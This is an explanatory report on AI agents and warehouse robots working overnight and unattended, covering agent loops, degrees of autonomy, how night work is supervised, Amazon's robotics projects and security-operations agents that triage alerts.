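# AI agents in warehouses, offices and security operations, and the move to round-the-clock work

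## What an AI agent is, and how work outside office hours is supervised

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, for example by sending a message, changing a record or directing a machine. Businesses started giving agents office and security work in about 2023. By then, some warehouses had already been running mobile robots on every shift for years. Agents now do some of their work at night, at weekends and for days at a stretch with no person watching. This affects how far a mistake can spread before anyone stops it, and which jobs still need someone awake.

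An example set on one night, with fictitious companies, shows the range of work agents do and how people supervise it. At ten past three on a Wednesday morning, wheeled robots in a warehouse carry racks of goods to stations where six people on the night shift pick items into boxes. A technician walks out to free a robot that has stopped at a piece of fallen packaging. At an online shop, nobody is working in the customer service office when a customer writes that her parcel never came. A software agent looks up the order, finds that the carrier lost it and refunds her £38. Nobody at the shop will know about the refund before morning, and it's possible that nobody will ever check it. In a security operations centre (SOC, the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them), one analyst is on duty. An agent has worked through the night's alerts, discarded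 the false ones and shown her one about a login to an accountant's account from a country where the firm has no staff. The agent proposes disabling the account, but she has to approve this first.

So the warehouse has people on the floor, the security agent has a person it must wait for, and the refund agent has nobody.

### The agent loop

The refund took perhaps five turns of a loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that the developer of the Claude models first published in December 2024, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment. A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot touch a database by itself, so ordinary software around it does the touching:

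1. The software gives the model a goal: the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message, and a list of tools with a description of each (look up an order, query the carrier, issue a refund, pass the case to a person).
2. The model produces the next move, usually a request for one tool with the details filled in. Here it is a lookup of orders under the customer's email address.
3. The software checks the request against the agent's permissions and carries it out.
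4. The result comes back (sent nine days ago, no delivery recorded), and the software adds it to the text.
5. The model runs again on the longer text and produces the next step, a query to the carrier. The loop continues until the model produces a final reply or a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, ends it.

The returned result shows what actually happened, whereas the model alone could only produce a plausible guess. But the result can also be wrong, and Anthropic warns that errors can compound. If the first lookup returns another customer's order, every later round builds on it, and the refund may go to the wrong person even if the agent makes no further mistakes.

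The shop could write into the agent's instructions that refunds must stay under £50, or it could build a refund tool that rejects anything larger. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends considering fixed safeguards like the tool's limit, especially for riskier actions. A model may fail to follow an instruction, but the tool applies its limit whatever text the model produces, even when no one is awake to enforce it.

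### Chatbots, scripts and robot controllers

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agent products without choosing among the existing definitions. Its working criteria instead require a product to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer, and adapt to new tasks. The last criterion would exclude the shop's refund agent, which does one narrow job, although it runs the same loop as the others.

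A simple chatbot returns one output for each query and leaves any further steps to the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast this with agents that carry out many intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does damage when a user acts on its output, whereas an agent can do the damage directly. A chat window doesn't distinguish the two, because agents can have one too. In Staufer and colleagues' index, 12 of the 30 products are chat applications with tools attached.

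Fixed scripts are the older way to automate office work. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places scripts and agents on one continuum, according to how much of a task the designers decide in advance and how much the system decides while running. A script for lost parcels might have a single rule that issues a refund if the carrier's status is "lost" and the value is under £50. The script works at any hour, and more predictably than a model would. But if the customer writes that the parcel arrived with somebody else's shoes in it, the script has no rule to apply. An agent can look up the order, find which other parcel left the same packing station and propose an exchange, though it may also get this wrong in a way that no one foresaw.

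Most business systems called "agents" fall between these extremes. The same framework reports that most of the enterprise deployments its authors observed were workflows with agentic steps, in which people had fixed the order of work and a model carried out certain stages. IMDA likewise describes most enterprise implementations as hybrids of fixed rules and some autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found structured workflows in 16 of the 20 cases it studied through interviews. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they collected the data between April and November 2025, so the study is better evidence of how teams built agents then than of how common each design is now.

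A conventional robot controller also runs in a loop, but a much faster one. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, compares the robot's position with the planned path and corrects the motors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The controller fits that definition but not the narrower one used for business software, because engineers decided in advance how it responds to each reading, and no AI model works out which steps lead to a goal. Independence from people does not distinguish such agents from other machines. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) cites a ten-level scale of robot autonomy, from manual control to full automation, and a machine can rank high on such a scale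 without a language model.

Much warehouse automation is therefore not an AI agent. This report covers it because warehouses had machines working through the night before offices did, and had to decide who frees a stuck robot at 3 a.m., who may stop the whole floor, and how many people a shift still needs. At the extreme, called lights-out operation, there are no workers on site. The two technologies can also be combined, since an agent acts through tools and a fleet of robots can be one of them.

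### Deployment and degrees of independence

Deployment means use in real operations, where errors have consequences. A pilot is a limited trial, such as six weeks on one product line with staff checking every case. An announcement states only what a company intends to do. Published figures often do not distinguish between these. Pan and colleagues use "deployed" for both production and pilot systems; of their 20 interview cases, 14 were in production and 6 were pilots. The fact that a product is on sale also does not show that any particular business relies on it.

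A deployed agent can have more or less independence. For the suspicious login in the SOC, there are four degrees:

1. The agent recommends. It reports that the login looks like theft and suggests disabling the account, and the analyst does so herself or decides against it.
2. The agent acts after approval. It prepares the action and waits until she agrees, an arrangement that many texts call "human in the loop".
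3. The agent acts under supervision. It disables the account without asking, while she monitors it and can interrupt ("human on the loop").
4. The agent acts unattended. It disables the account while no person is watching or approving, though someone may read the log later.

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), and IMDA draws on their work to define four degrees of human involvement. At the top level of both scales, the person only observes. That category is too coarse for night work, because it covers both an analyst who watches the agent and can switch it off, and a manager who reads the log the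 next morning, too late to stop what the agent did overnight.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. A highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. An agent can also have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. In an example from Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary of the Singapore guidance, the agent may propose moderately severe fixes but needs a person's approval to carry them out, and it is not allowed to change permissions at all.

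Some definitions of an AI agent include independence from human supervision. An article for employers in the National Law Review says an AI agent plans and decides "without meaningful human oversight", then advises employers to consider who will supervise it and how. The advice is sounder than the definition, because in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

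Calling an agent "fully autonomous" is a stronger claim than calling it "unattended". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, repeats an earlier judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be right on a strict reading, but agents with less autonomy can still run unattended at night. The shop's refund agent is unattended at ten past three in the morning, even though it has one job and a small spending limit and would hand a difficult case to a person.

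How closely an agent is supervised can change even if nobody changes its settings. An agent supervised at five in the afternoon is unattended at seven if the supervisor has gone home and nobody has taken over.

### How organisations covered the night before agents

The oldest arrangement is shift work, which is used in hospitals, factories, large warehouses and many SOCs. An employer divides the day into shifts, often three of eight hours, and puts a new crew on each. This is expensive because filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working forty hours each. But it provides a person who is present, awake and already familiar with the night's events.

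At a handover between shifts, the outgoing worker tells the incoming one what is unfinished and what looked odd, in a conversation, a written log or both. The next shift must rediscover anything she leaves out. Companies with offices in several time zones can pass work from one office to the next so that everybody works in daylight, but every handover is then long-distance. An agent that runs overnight needs a handover too. Its log may record every tool call, which is more than a tired worker would write down, but that may make it too long for anyone to read in full.

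On-call duty costs less than a night shift. The worker is off site or asleep but must respond when alerted, and if she does not answer within a set time, the alert usually goes to somebody else. On-call duty suits rare, urgent problems. Its weakness is the delay between the alert and a useful decision, since she has to wake up, log in and work out what has happened. It also depends on something raising an alert, which does not happen when a refund is processed correctly but goes to the wrong customer.

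Many offices close overnight. Messages and invoices wait, and a customer with a missing parcel gets a reply when the office reopens. Closing is also an easily overlooked form of control, because if a payment needs a clerk, nobody can send a wrong one while the office is closed.

Agents have to fit into one of these arrangements, and approval before action is the least suited to nights. If the approver is asleep, either the agent waits or someone wakes the approver. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This delays a refund by a few hours, but it lets an intruder keep using a stolen account until morning. A firm that cannot accept this must pay for a night analyst, wake someone, or let the agent disable accounts by itself. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users faced with repeated requests stop paying close attention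 to what they approve, and waking them repeatedly is unlikely to improve their attention.

### Three meanings of "around the clock"

Companies say that a system works around the clock when they may mean any of three things.

One meaning of "round-the-clock" is that an agent is available at any hour. A chatbot on a shop's website and a cash machine both meet that description. Availability describes when work can start, but not how long it lasts or who is watching it.

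Another is that it runs a single task for many hours. In ordinary use in early 2026, the measured durations were short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, needed an answer or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These durations are different from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The same study cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success. The model itself might finish such a task in far less time.

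The remaining meaning is that the system acts when nobody is watching, and only this removes supervision. It does not depend on how long the work takes. The £38 refund was unattended and took under a minute, while an engineer can sit beside an agent for a whole working day. Overnight work can also be supervised where it matters. Fifteen of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied could work without a user waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in overnight batches. If such a batch produces only drafts, and an expert approves them in the morning before anything happens, the consequential step is still supervised even though nobody watched the computing.

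Coding agents are a less comfortable middle case. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's blog post, Osmani describes engineers who hand over a bounded task and stay near enough to interrupt. He adds that because engineers also need to sleep, checking is shifting towards evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. An engineer can use that evidence in the morning to check whether the code works, but by then it is too late to stop the agent from deleting the wrong files overnight.

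It is hard to tell how much agent work is unattended in this sense. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. However, Anthropic's own model classified the calls from the text around each one, and the company notes that its customers may have people reviewing actions later, where it cannot see them.

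## Warehouses since 2012: robots on every shift, people for the exceptions

On 19 March 2012 Amazon announced that it would pay about $775 million for Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that built wheeled robots for warehouses. Retailers such as Staples, Gap and Walgreens were already using Kiva's robots. After the purchase Kiva stopped marketing them to other companies, and rival manufacturers later brought out similar machines. By June 2019 Amazon had more than 200,000 robots, and in July 2025 it announced its millionth, which went to a warehouse in Japan. Amazon had 1.56 million employees at the end of 2024, according to Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication.

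The robots can work through the night, but the warehouses that use them still need people then too. Most of the robots carry goods from place to place. People still do much of the picking up and putting down, and they deal with whatever goes wrong.

### Bringing the shelf to the picker

Mick Mountz, one of Kiva's founders, had worked at Webvan, an online grocer that went bankrupt in 2001, in large part because filling each order cost so much. Kiva's idea was that pickers should stop walking to the shelves and robots should carry the shelves to the pickers. The industry calls this arrangement goods-to-person. An order for a paperback goes like this:

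1. Software finds a pod (a free-standing set of shelves full of mixed goods) that holds a copy, and sends a robot to it.
2. The robot drives underneath, lifts the pod and carries it across the floor, reading bar-code markers on the ground to find its way.
3. At a workstation on the edge of the storage area, a picker who has not moved from her place takes out the paperback.
4. The robot carries the pod back into storage, and another robot brings up the next one.

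Workers store new stock the same way, with a robot bringing them a pod that has some free space to fill. On Amazon's sorting floors, each robot carries one parcel to the chute for its destination, where a small conveyor belt on the robot's back ejects it.

Amazon keeps its pod-carrying robots in fenced areas that only trained staff may enter. In 2019 it introduced a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down or stop when the wearer walks in. In 2022 it unveiled Proteus, its first mobile robot to use cameras and sensors to move among people without floor markers.

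### Why robots could carry before they could grasp

A robot that carries pods has a simple task. *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper from Amazon Robotics on software for robot fleets, lists everything such a robot can do: drive forward a number of floor positions, turn 90 or 180 degrees, load or unload, or wait. The floor is a map of fixed positions and the permitted moves between them. Engineers designed the markers and pods to suit the robot, which carries a pod the same way whatever the shelves hold.

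A gripper has to handle objects as different as socks and saucepans. In 2015 Amazon held a contest for research teams whose robots had to pick mixed items. According to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person doing a harder version of the task picks about 400 an hour with hardly any errors.

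Ten years later, robots were almost as fast as people at one such task. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that stows goods, or puts new stock into pods. The task is difficult because one warehouse may hold more than a million different products, new ones keep arriving, and each bin in a pod is a crowded fabric pocket with elastic bands across the front. Workers did this job by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

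In the robotic version, a person first checks each item for damage, sets aside items the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. One person can feed three robotic cells. Cameras photograph the pod, and software matches up to 32 waiting items against as many as 52 bins. One machine pulls the elastic bands aside while a robot arm pushes the bin's contents over with a thin metal plank and slides the new item in. If the arm meets too much resistance, it holds on to the item and sends it back for another attempt.

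In March 2025 these robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. Human observers checked 100,000 of the robots' attempts. The robots succeeded in 85.86% of them and failed to insert the item but kept it safe in another 9.31%. In 3.77% of attempts something fell on the floor, which at 224 successful stows an hour comes to roughly ten fallen items per robot per hour. The engineers designed the system to run for more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week, on about 80% of the warehouse's items, so people would still have to stow the remaining fifth.

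### The Puma warehouse in Torrance

In November 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* described a warehouse in Torrance, in Los Angeles County, where the shipping and logistics company Maersk stores shoes, clothes and backpacks for Puma. The robots come from AutoStore, a company with headquarters in Norway and New Hampshire that installed its first commercial system in 2005. Boxes stand in tight stacks inside a large grid with no aisles, and the robots roll across the top to fetch the boxes each order requires. The warehouse has 170 robots, which manage up to 175,000 boxes and can process 20 million items a year. The newspaper reports that the robots are able to work 99.7% of the time.

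It doesn't explain how the 99.7% figure was calculated, but it would be a good record under either of two readings. If it is an average over the individual robots, about half a robot is out of action at any moment, or about 12 robot-hours a day. If it describes the system as a whole, the grid is stopped for about 26 hours a year.

But nearly 100 people also work in the building. They help load clothing into the grid, and they pack individual orders by hand after the system has sorted them. People therefore tend to handle a pair of trainers both before it enters the grid and after it leaves, and the 99.7% covers only the stage in between.

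If everyone went home at ten in the evening, the robots would still have power, and their uptime might not fall. But they could fetch boxes only until the packing stations were full, and no new stock would enter the grid. To run the site with nobody in it, Maersk would have to mechanise the loading and packing, and find some way to handle the "decision-making, problem-solving" that its head of contract logistics says its staff now do more of.

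The newspaper reports that the robots work around the clock. Ellen Brune, a vice president at AutoStore, told it that they will "run two shifts" with no overtime pay, though she may have been speaking about customers in general. Two ordinary shifts would cover sixteen hours. The robots are available at any hour, but how many hours they spend producing parcels depends on when Maersk staffs the stations.

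Amazon's bigger sites mix people and machines in much the same way, though they have automated more of the packing. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of a building in Kent that can handle more than a million items a day. The building uses robots, pods and automatic packaging machines alongside employees at workstations.

### DeepFleet: software that predicts traffic

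A storage floor with hundreds of robots has traffic jams. When one robot waits for another, the robots behind it wait too, and the delay can spread across the floor or end in a deadlock. Older routing methods search for paths that do not collide, for example by planning one robot's route and then fitting the next robot's around it. According to the *DeepFleet* paper, such methods often do well with simplified robots but struggle at scale once the simulation includes realistic motion and physical limits.

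Amazon announced its DeepFleet software in July 2025, along with its millionth robot. The software is a family of models trained on records of robot movements in Amazon's warehouses. They learn to predict what each robot on a floor will do next, much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The engineers tried four designs and tested how well each forecast the next 60 seconds, using seven days of data from seven floors that they had left out of the training.

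| Design | What the model takes in | Parameters | Error in position | Error in congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and what is close to it | 97 million | 8.68 m | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot plus the whole floor | 840 million | 16.11 m | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a picture, one pixel per position | 900 million | 25.02 m | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked positions | 13 million | 10.75 m | 14.22% |

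Congestion here means the share of travel time that robots lose because they get in each other's way. If a group of trips takes 100 minutes, and would take 80 if robots could pass through each other, congestion is 20%. With an error of 3.4%, the model would predict about 19.3% or 20.7%. The two designs that concentrate on local interactions predicted positions best, with far fewer parameters, which makes sense if jams start between neighbours and spread from there. The engineers caution that the models differed too much in size for a direct comparison, and the amounts of training data also differed.

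Amazon says DeepFleet cuts its robots' travel time by 10%. Digital Commerce 360 reports this as an expected improvement, but also quotes Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics, describing the reduction as if it had already happened. The tests above don't show whether it has, because they measure forecasts rather than travel time. The paper describes congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications the models are meant to support. The only support for the 10% figure is therefore Amazon's own statement. Even if the figure is right, moving robots faster between workstations doesn't replace the people who work there.

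### Project Eluna: software that advises managers

DeepFleet is not an AI agent as this report uses the term. Project Eluna, which Amazon unveiled in October 2025, is closer to one. Amazon calls it an agentic system that reasons through complex warehouse situations and recommends actions. It uses past and live data from the building, and a manager can ask it where to move people to avoid a bottleneck. The manager decides what to do, so Eluna has the lowest degree of independence.

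Amazon planned to pilot it at one fulfilment centre in Tennessee over the 2025 holiday season, starting with parcel sorting. Chain Store Age's *New Amazon supply chain solutions include agentic AI smart glasses* lists later uses Amazon had in mind, including preventive safety measures, staff rotations to reduce physical strain, and better maintenance schedules.

It is harder to establish whether Amazon ever used Eluna outside Tennessee. Amazon's summary of the launch event places Eluna and a new robot, Blue Jay, "in fulfillment centers across the U.S.", which sounds like a national rollout. But its detailed announcement mentions one site for each and describes Eluna's pilot as still to come. Amazon added a note about Blue Jay to that announcement in February 2026 but did not change its description of Eluna as a forthcoming pilot. By December 2026, there seem to have been no public reports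 of a wider rollout or of measured results from the pilot. On the public evidence Eluna remains a pilot, though Amazon may be using it more widely without saying so.

### Blue Jay, Stretch and the humanoids

In the note it added on 25 February 2026, Amazon said it was no longer using Blue Jay in operations. Four months earlier it had presented Blue Jay as a set of coordinated robot arms that could pick, stow and consolidate goods in one place, doing the work of three separate robotic stations. Amazon was testing it at a site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores. Amazon was especially proud of having developed Blue Jay in just over a year, when earlier robots had taken three years or more. Development was faster because engineers could try out dozens of prototypes in detailed simulations.

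BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes the end of the Blue Jay project to high cost, difficulty of manufacture, a poor fit with the way the warehouses work, and a change in Amazon's plans for its buildings. Faster design would not have helped much with any of these. Amazon gives a milder account in TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, describing Blue Jay as a prototype whose technology and staff have moved to other robots. TechRadar adds that Amazon did not make clear at the launch that Blue Jay was a prototype. Reusing the technology is plausible, and prototypes do fail, but anyone who counted Blue Jay as a deployment in October 2025 was wrong by February 2026.

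Despite the abandonment, Amazon told investors in July 2026 that it expected to more than double its fleet of robot arms during the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Climbs As Amazon Reportedly Plans Automation Initiative*. The article also cites a Business Insider report on Project Tetromino, a plan for fully automated delivery stations with a $103 million pilot in 2028. Amazon called Tetromino an early-stage concept and disputed the figures and dates. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* reports that Amazon was testing a new version of Proteus in its labs and planned to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Workers can give this version orders in plain language.

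Stretch, a mobile robot made by Boston Dynamics, has a better record. It unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers, which is heavy work and can be dangerously hot or cold. In December 2026 the company announced that Stretch had unloaded 50 million boxes across its customers' sites and was unloading about 800,000 more each week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). The customers include DHL, Gap, Maersk and Puma. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and the total doesn't measure how often a worker had to climb in and help the robot, but the volumes are too large for a pilot. It probably helps that Stretch handles closed boxes, which vary much less than their contents.

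Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses, signed a contract in June 2024 for Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, after a pilot in late 2023. GXO (2024) called the deal the first formal commercial deployment of humanoids in the industry. At a Georgia warehouse that handles goods for the clothing brand Spanx, Digit takes totes (plastic carrying boxes) from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. GXO pays for Digit as a service.

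By October 2026 the Georgia robots had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility Robotics (2026). That is about 120 a day over the 28 months since the contract. The worldwide Stretch fleet unloads more than 100,000 boxes every day. This is a rough comparison of one site with many, but it suggests Digit has done real work on a small scale.

GXO, already a paying customer for Digit, plans to use the robot at two more warehouses, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, from early 2027. Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese report, notes that neither site is running yet and that the companies have not disclosed the number of robots, the contract's value or the return on investment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the robots save money.

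GXO's other humanoid plan is bigger and more conditional. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with Apptronik for up to 1,000 of its Apollo humanoids over four years. Under the terms reported in Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials of picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes begin in 2027. The companies will judge each use against agreed productivity and safety targets, and they intend to proceed only if the robots meet them. The first deployment would follow in North America in late 2027. GXO has over 150,000 workers and more than 1,000 facilities, so even 1,000 robots would average less than one per facility.

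### Lights-out operation and the Geek+ plan

Some factories already run lights-out, with no workers on site, for at least part of the day. The Japanese company Fanuc has run a lights-out plant since 2001, where robots build other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. A few machine shops let computer-controlled machines cut parts unattended overnight or at weekends, though shops commonly keep someone available. Few factories do all their production this way.

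Warehouses are harder to automate than factories. A factory can make the same few parts all night, and its engineers can arrange for each part to reach the machine in the same position. An online retailer's warehouse receives whatever its suppliers send and ships whatever its customers order, and tomorrow's stock may include a product that its robots have never handled.

On 10 November 2026 Geekplus (2026), a Chinese maker of warehouse robots that brands itself Geek+, announced its 24/7 Warehouse Autonomy Plan. The company wants warehouses to keep filling orders overnight and at weekends with fewer night staff and less continuous on-site supervision. Under the plan, robots with better perception and planning would take over more of the picking and handling, and AI agents in the warehouse software would spot faults, find bottlenecks and recommend changes. Geek+ hopes the agents will eventually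 make more of these changes themselves.

This is a roadmap from Geek+, a company with robots and software subscriptions to sell. It announces a "long-term direction toward lights-out-capable operations", which falls well short of a lights-out warehouse. Its most useful part is its list of obstacles. Products change and vary in shape and material, and robots keep meeting rare exceptions they have not encountered before. Fleets, conveyors and orders depend on one another, so the software has to reschedule everything as conditions change. Long runs also require equipment that tolerates faults, diagnoses them reliably and recovers. Geek+ concedes that many dexterous tasks and unexpected exceptions still need people, and that automation has to make economic sense in different kinds of warehouse. Companies have good reason to play down such difficulties in their own press releases, so the admission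 is fairly strong evidence that nobody at Geek+ considers them solved.

### Why a jam needs somebody in the building

When a warehouse robot stops in the middle of an aisle at night because its software has crashed, an on-call engineer may be able to log in from home and restart it. If a strip of packaging is wrapped round a wheel, the engineer may be able to identify the problem remotely, but somebody has to enter the fenced area and remove the packaging by hand, with the nearby robots slowed or stopped.

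Hudson and colleagues say that a stowing robot has to run without needing a person to step in, for example to clear a jam, restart a subsystem or nudge the robot along. A person may be able to restart a subsystem remotely, but clearing a jam requires someone on site. If a crash leaves the robot holding an item half inside a bin, however, a restart alone may make things worse.

Some physical repairs can also wait until morning, depending on where the fault is. On a grid of 170 robots, one that breaks down in a corner makes little difference overnight, but in a busy lane it holds up the others, and pods leave little room to drive round it. How long a site can run unattended therefore depends on how often faults occur and how much each one disrupts other work. The stowing robots of 2025 would have done badly unattended. At their measured drop rate, the three cells that one person feeds would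 leave more than 200 items on the floor in an eight-hour night. Fallen goods were also the leading cause of damage.

On-call duty works less well in a warehouse than in an office. An engineer who lives forty minutes away can start on a software fault from home, but she has to travel in to clear a jam. A warehouse can tolerate that delay once a month, but if jams happen several times a night, it's cheaper to keep a technician on site. Geek+ intends robots to do some of the physical recovery eventually, though a robot sent to free another can also get stuck.

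One of Amazon's newer warehouses, in Shreveport, Louisiana, has ten times as many robots as a typical site and, according to Dresser, needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. If both comparisons use the same kind of site, each of those employees looks after nearly eight times as many robots as at a typical site. A building can therefore add maintenance jobs even though internal documents reported in 2025 indicate that Amazon is looking to automation to avoid future hiring.

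## Security operations: from scripted responses to agents that investigate alerts

Almost everything an analyst does in a security operations centre happens on a screen, whereas a jammed warehouse robot needs somebody in the building. Analysts read logs, look up internet addresses, disable accounts and cut machines off the network. Software can do all of these things at any hour. Many attackers strike at night, which gives companies another reason to have it working then.

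### Attacks outside office hours

The security company Sophos, in *Nowhere, man* (2026), analysed 661 cases that its response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware and carried out 79% of the data theft outside business hours. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. An early press copy in MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026) gives 65% for data theft, but the full report gives 78.85%.

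Attackers launch 88% of their ransomware outside normal working hours, which Sophos describes as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. If they ignored the clock, the figure would be about 70%, because working hours make up only 50 of the week's 168 hours. Hour for hour, they are about three times as likely to launch ransomware when the office is closed. Late evening is the busiest time. Of the 321 attacks since 2023 for which Sophos could establish a starting time, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m.

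The evidence on weekends is less clear. Sophos found that ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly across the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. But the Russian security company Bi.Zone found that 37% of encryption attacks in its cases came on a Sunday, according to CNews' *Bi.Zone* (2026), and that 15 public holidays accounted for more than 18% of the attacks in 2025. The two companies have different clients and probably see different attackers. On Sophos's figures, weeknights need cover as much as weekends do.

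Semperis (2025), which sells protection for login systems, found in an international survey that 78% of companies cut SOC staffing by half or more at weekends and holidays, and that 6% cut it entirely. Most of those that made cuts said they wanted to give employees time off, 47% said the business was closed, and 29% said they did not expect an attack.

All these companies benefit if customers worry about attacks at night. Sophos (2026), for example, recommends round-the-clock monitoring, which it sells. Its figures on attack times come from case records, which are better evidence than survey answers but cover only organisations that needed its help. Of those, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and small firms are the least likely to have anyone on a night shift.

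### Twenty-nine minutes against seventy-five

An intruder who gets into one computer usually wants to reach others. Breakout time is the security industry's term for how long it takes to get from the first machine to the next. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026), and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave the victim's network within four minutes.

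IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) describes a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, a vendor of AI for SOCs. Their investigations took about 75 minutes on average. Even if an analyst began at the moment of the break-in, the average intruder would reach a second machine before she was halfway through. At night she may start later because someone has to wake her. AI has helped some teams, but not enough to finish before the average intruder reaches that second machine. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), those using AI reported an average time saving of about a third, which would still leave 50 minutes.

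But breakout is an early stage of an attack, and much of the damage comes later. In Sophos's cases, the attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to target Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to what. Data theft came about three days after the start. An analyst who takes 75 minutes can therefore still prevent most of the harm if they open the right alert. But the organisations in Prophet Security's survey left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that one of these had later turned into a serious incident. These missed alerts seem a better argument for automated triage than the 27-second record, which few defences could match.

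### How much attackers use AI

CrowdStrike reports that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their activity by 89% in 2025. Sophos found no major AI-driven change in how attackers work. Its investigators verified only one case of an attacker using generative AI, a deepfake video that the intended victim promptly reported.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because CrowdStrike and Sophos count different things. CrowdStrike counts the activity of groups that use AI, even though a group may use it only to write convincing emails and do everything else by hand. Sophos counts only uses that its investigators could prove, and it concedes that proving a language model wrote a phishing email is nearly impossible. CrowdStrike's method therefore probably exaggerates AI's part in attacks, while Sophos's probably understates it. Securin (2026), another security vendor, concluded from 7,061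 ransomware victims that AI sped up the attackers' work in 2025 but people still made the operational decisions.

The best-known exception is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into organisations in several countries. The agent did most of the work, and people made the main decisions. Sophos was unlikely to see this campaign because its customers are mostly smaller firms whose attackers want money.

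Opinion inside Sophos seems to have shifted since then. In ITWeb's *AI-enabled attacks*, a Sophos engineer says that AI has accelerated attacks, and a regional head at the company describes a recent attack as almost completely autonomous, though he gives few details. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports that 84% of ransomware victims in a later Semperis survey said the attackers had used AI. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because victims can rarely know whether attackers used AI.

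Defenders can decide whether to speed up before settling the question, because 29 minutes is shorter than 75 whether the attacker is a person or software.

### One alert, handled by a script and by an agent

SOCs automated part of their work long before language models. Many use playbooks, which are fixed scripts for each type of alert.

Take again the night-time login to an accountant's account from abroad. A playbook might handle the alert like this:

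1. It looks up the internet address in a list of known malicious addresses.
2. If the address is on the list, it disables the account and opens a ticket.
3. If the address belongs to the firm's own remote-access service, it closes the alert.
4. It puts anything else in the analysts' queue.

The address turns out to be an ordinary home broadband connection, so the alert goes into the queue. If nobody is on duty, it stays there until morning.

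An agent with access to the same systems could go further:

1. It gathers the logs around the login. The visitor used the right password on an unfamiliar device, and four minutes later created a rule that moves incoming emails about invoices to a folder the accountant never opens.
2. It compares this with her history. She has logged in from one city for six months, has never created such a rule and has no trip in her calendar.
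3. It reaches a verdict of account theft and lists the evidence for it.
4. It either contains the attack, by disabling the account and ending any open sessions, or escalates the case to a person with a recommendation.

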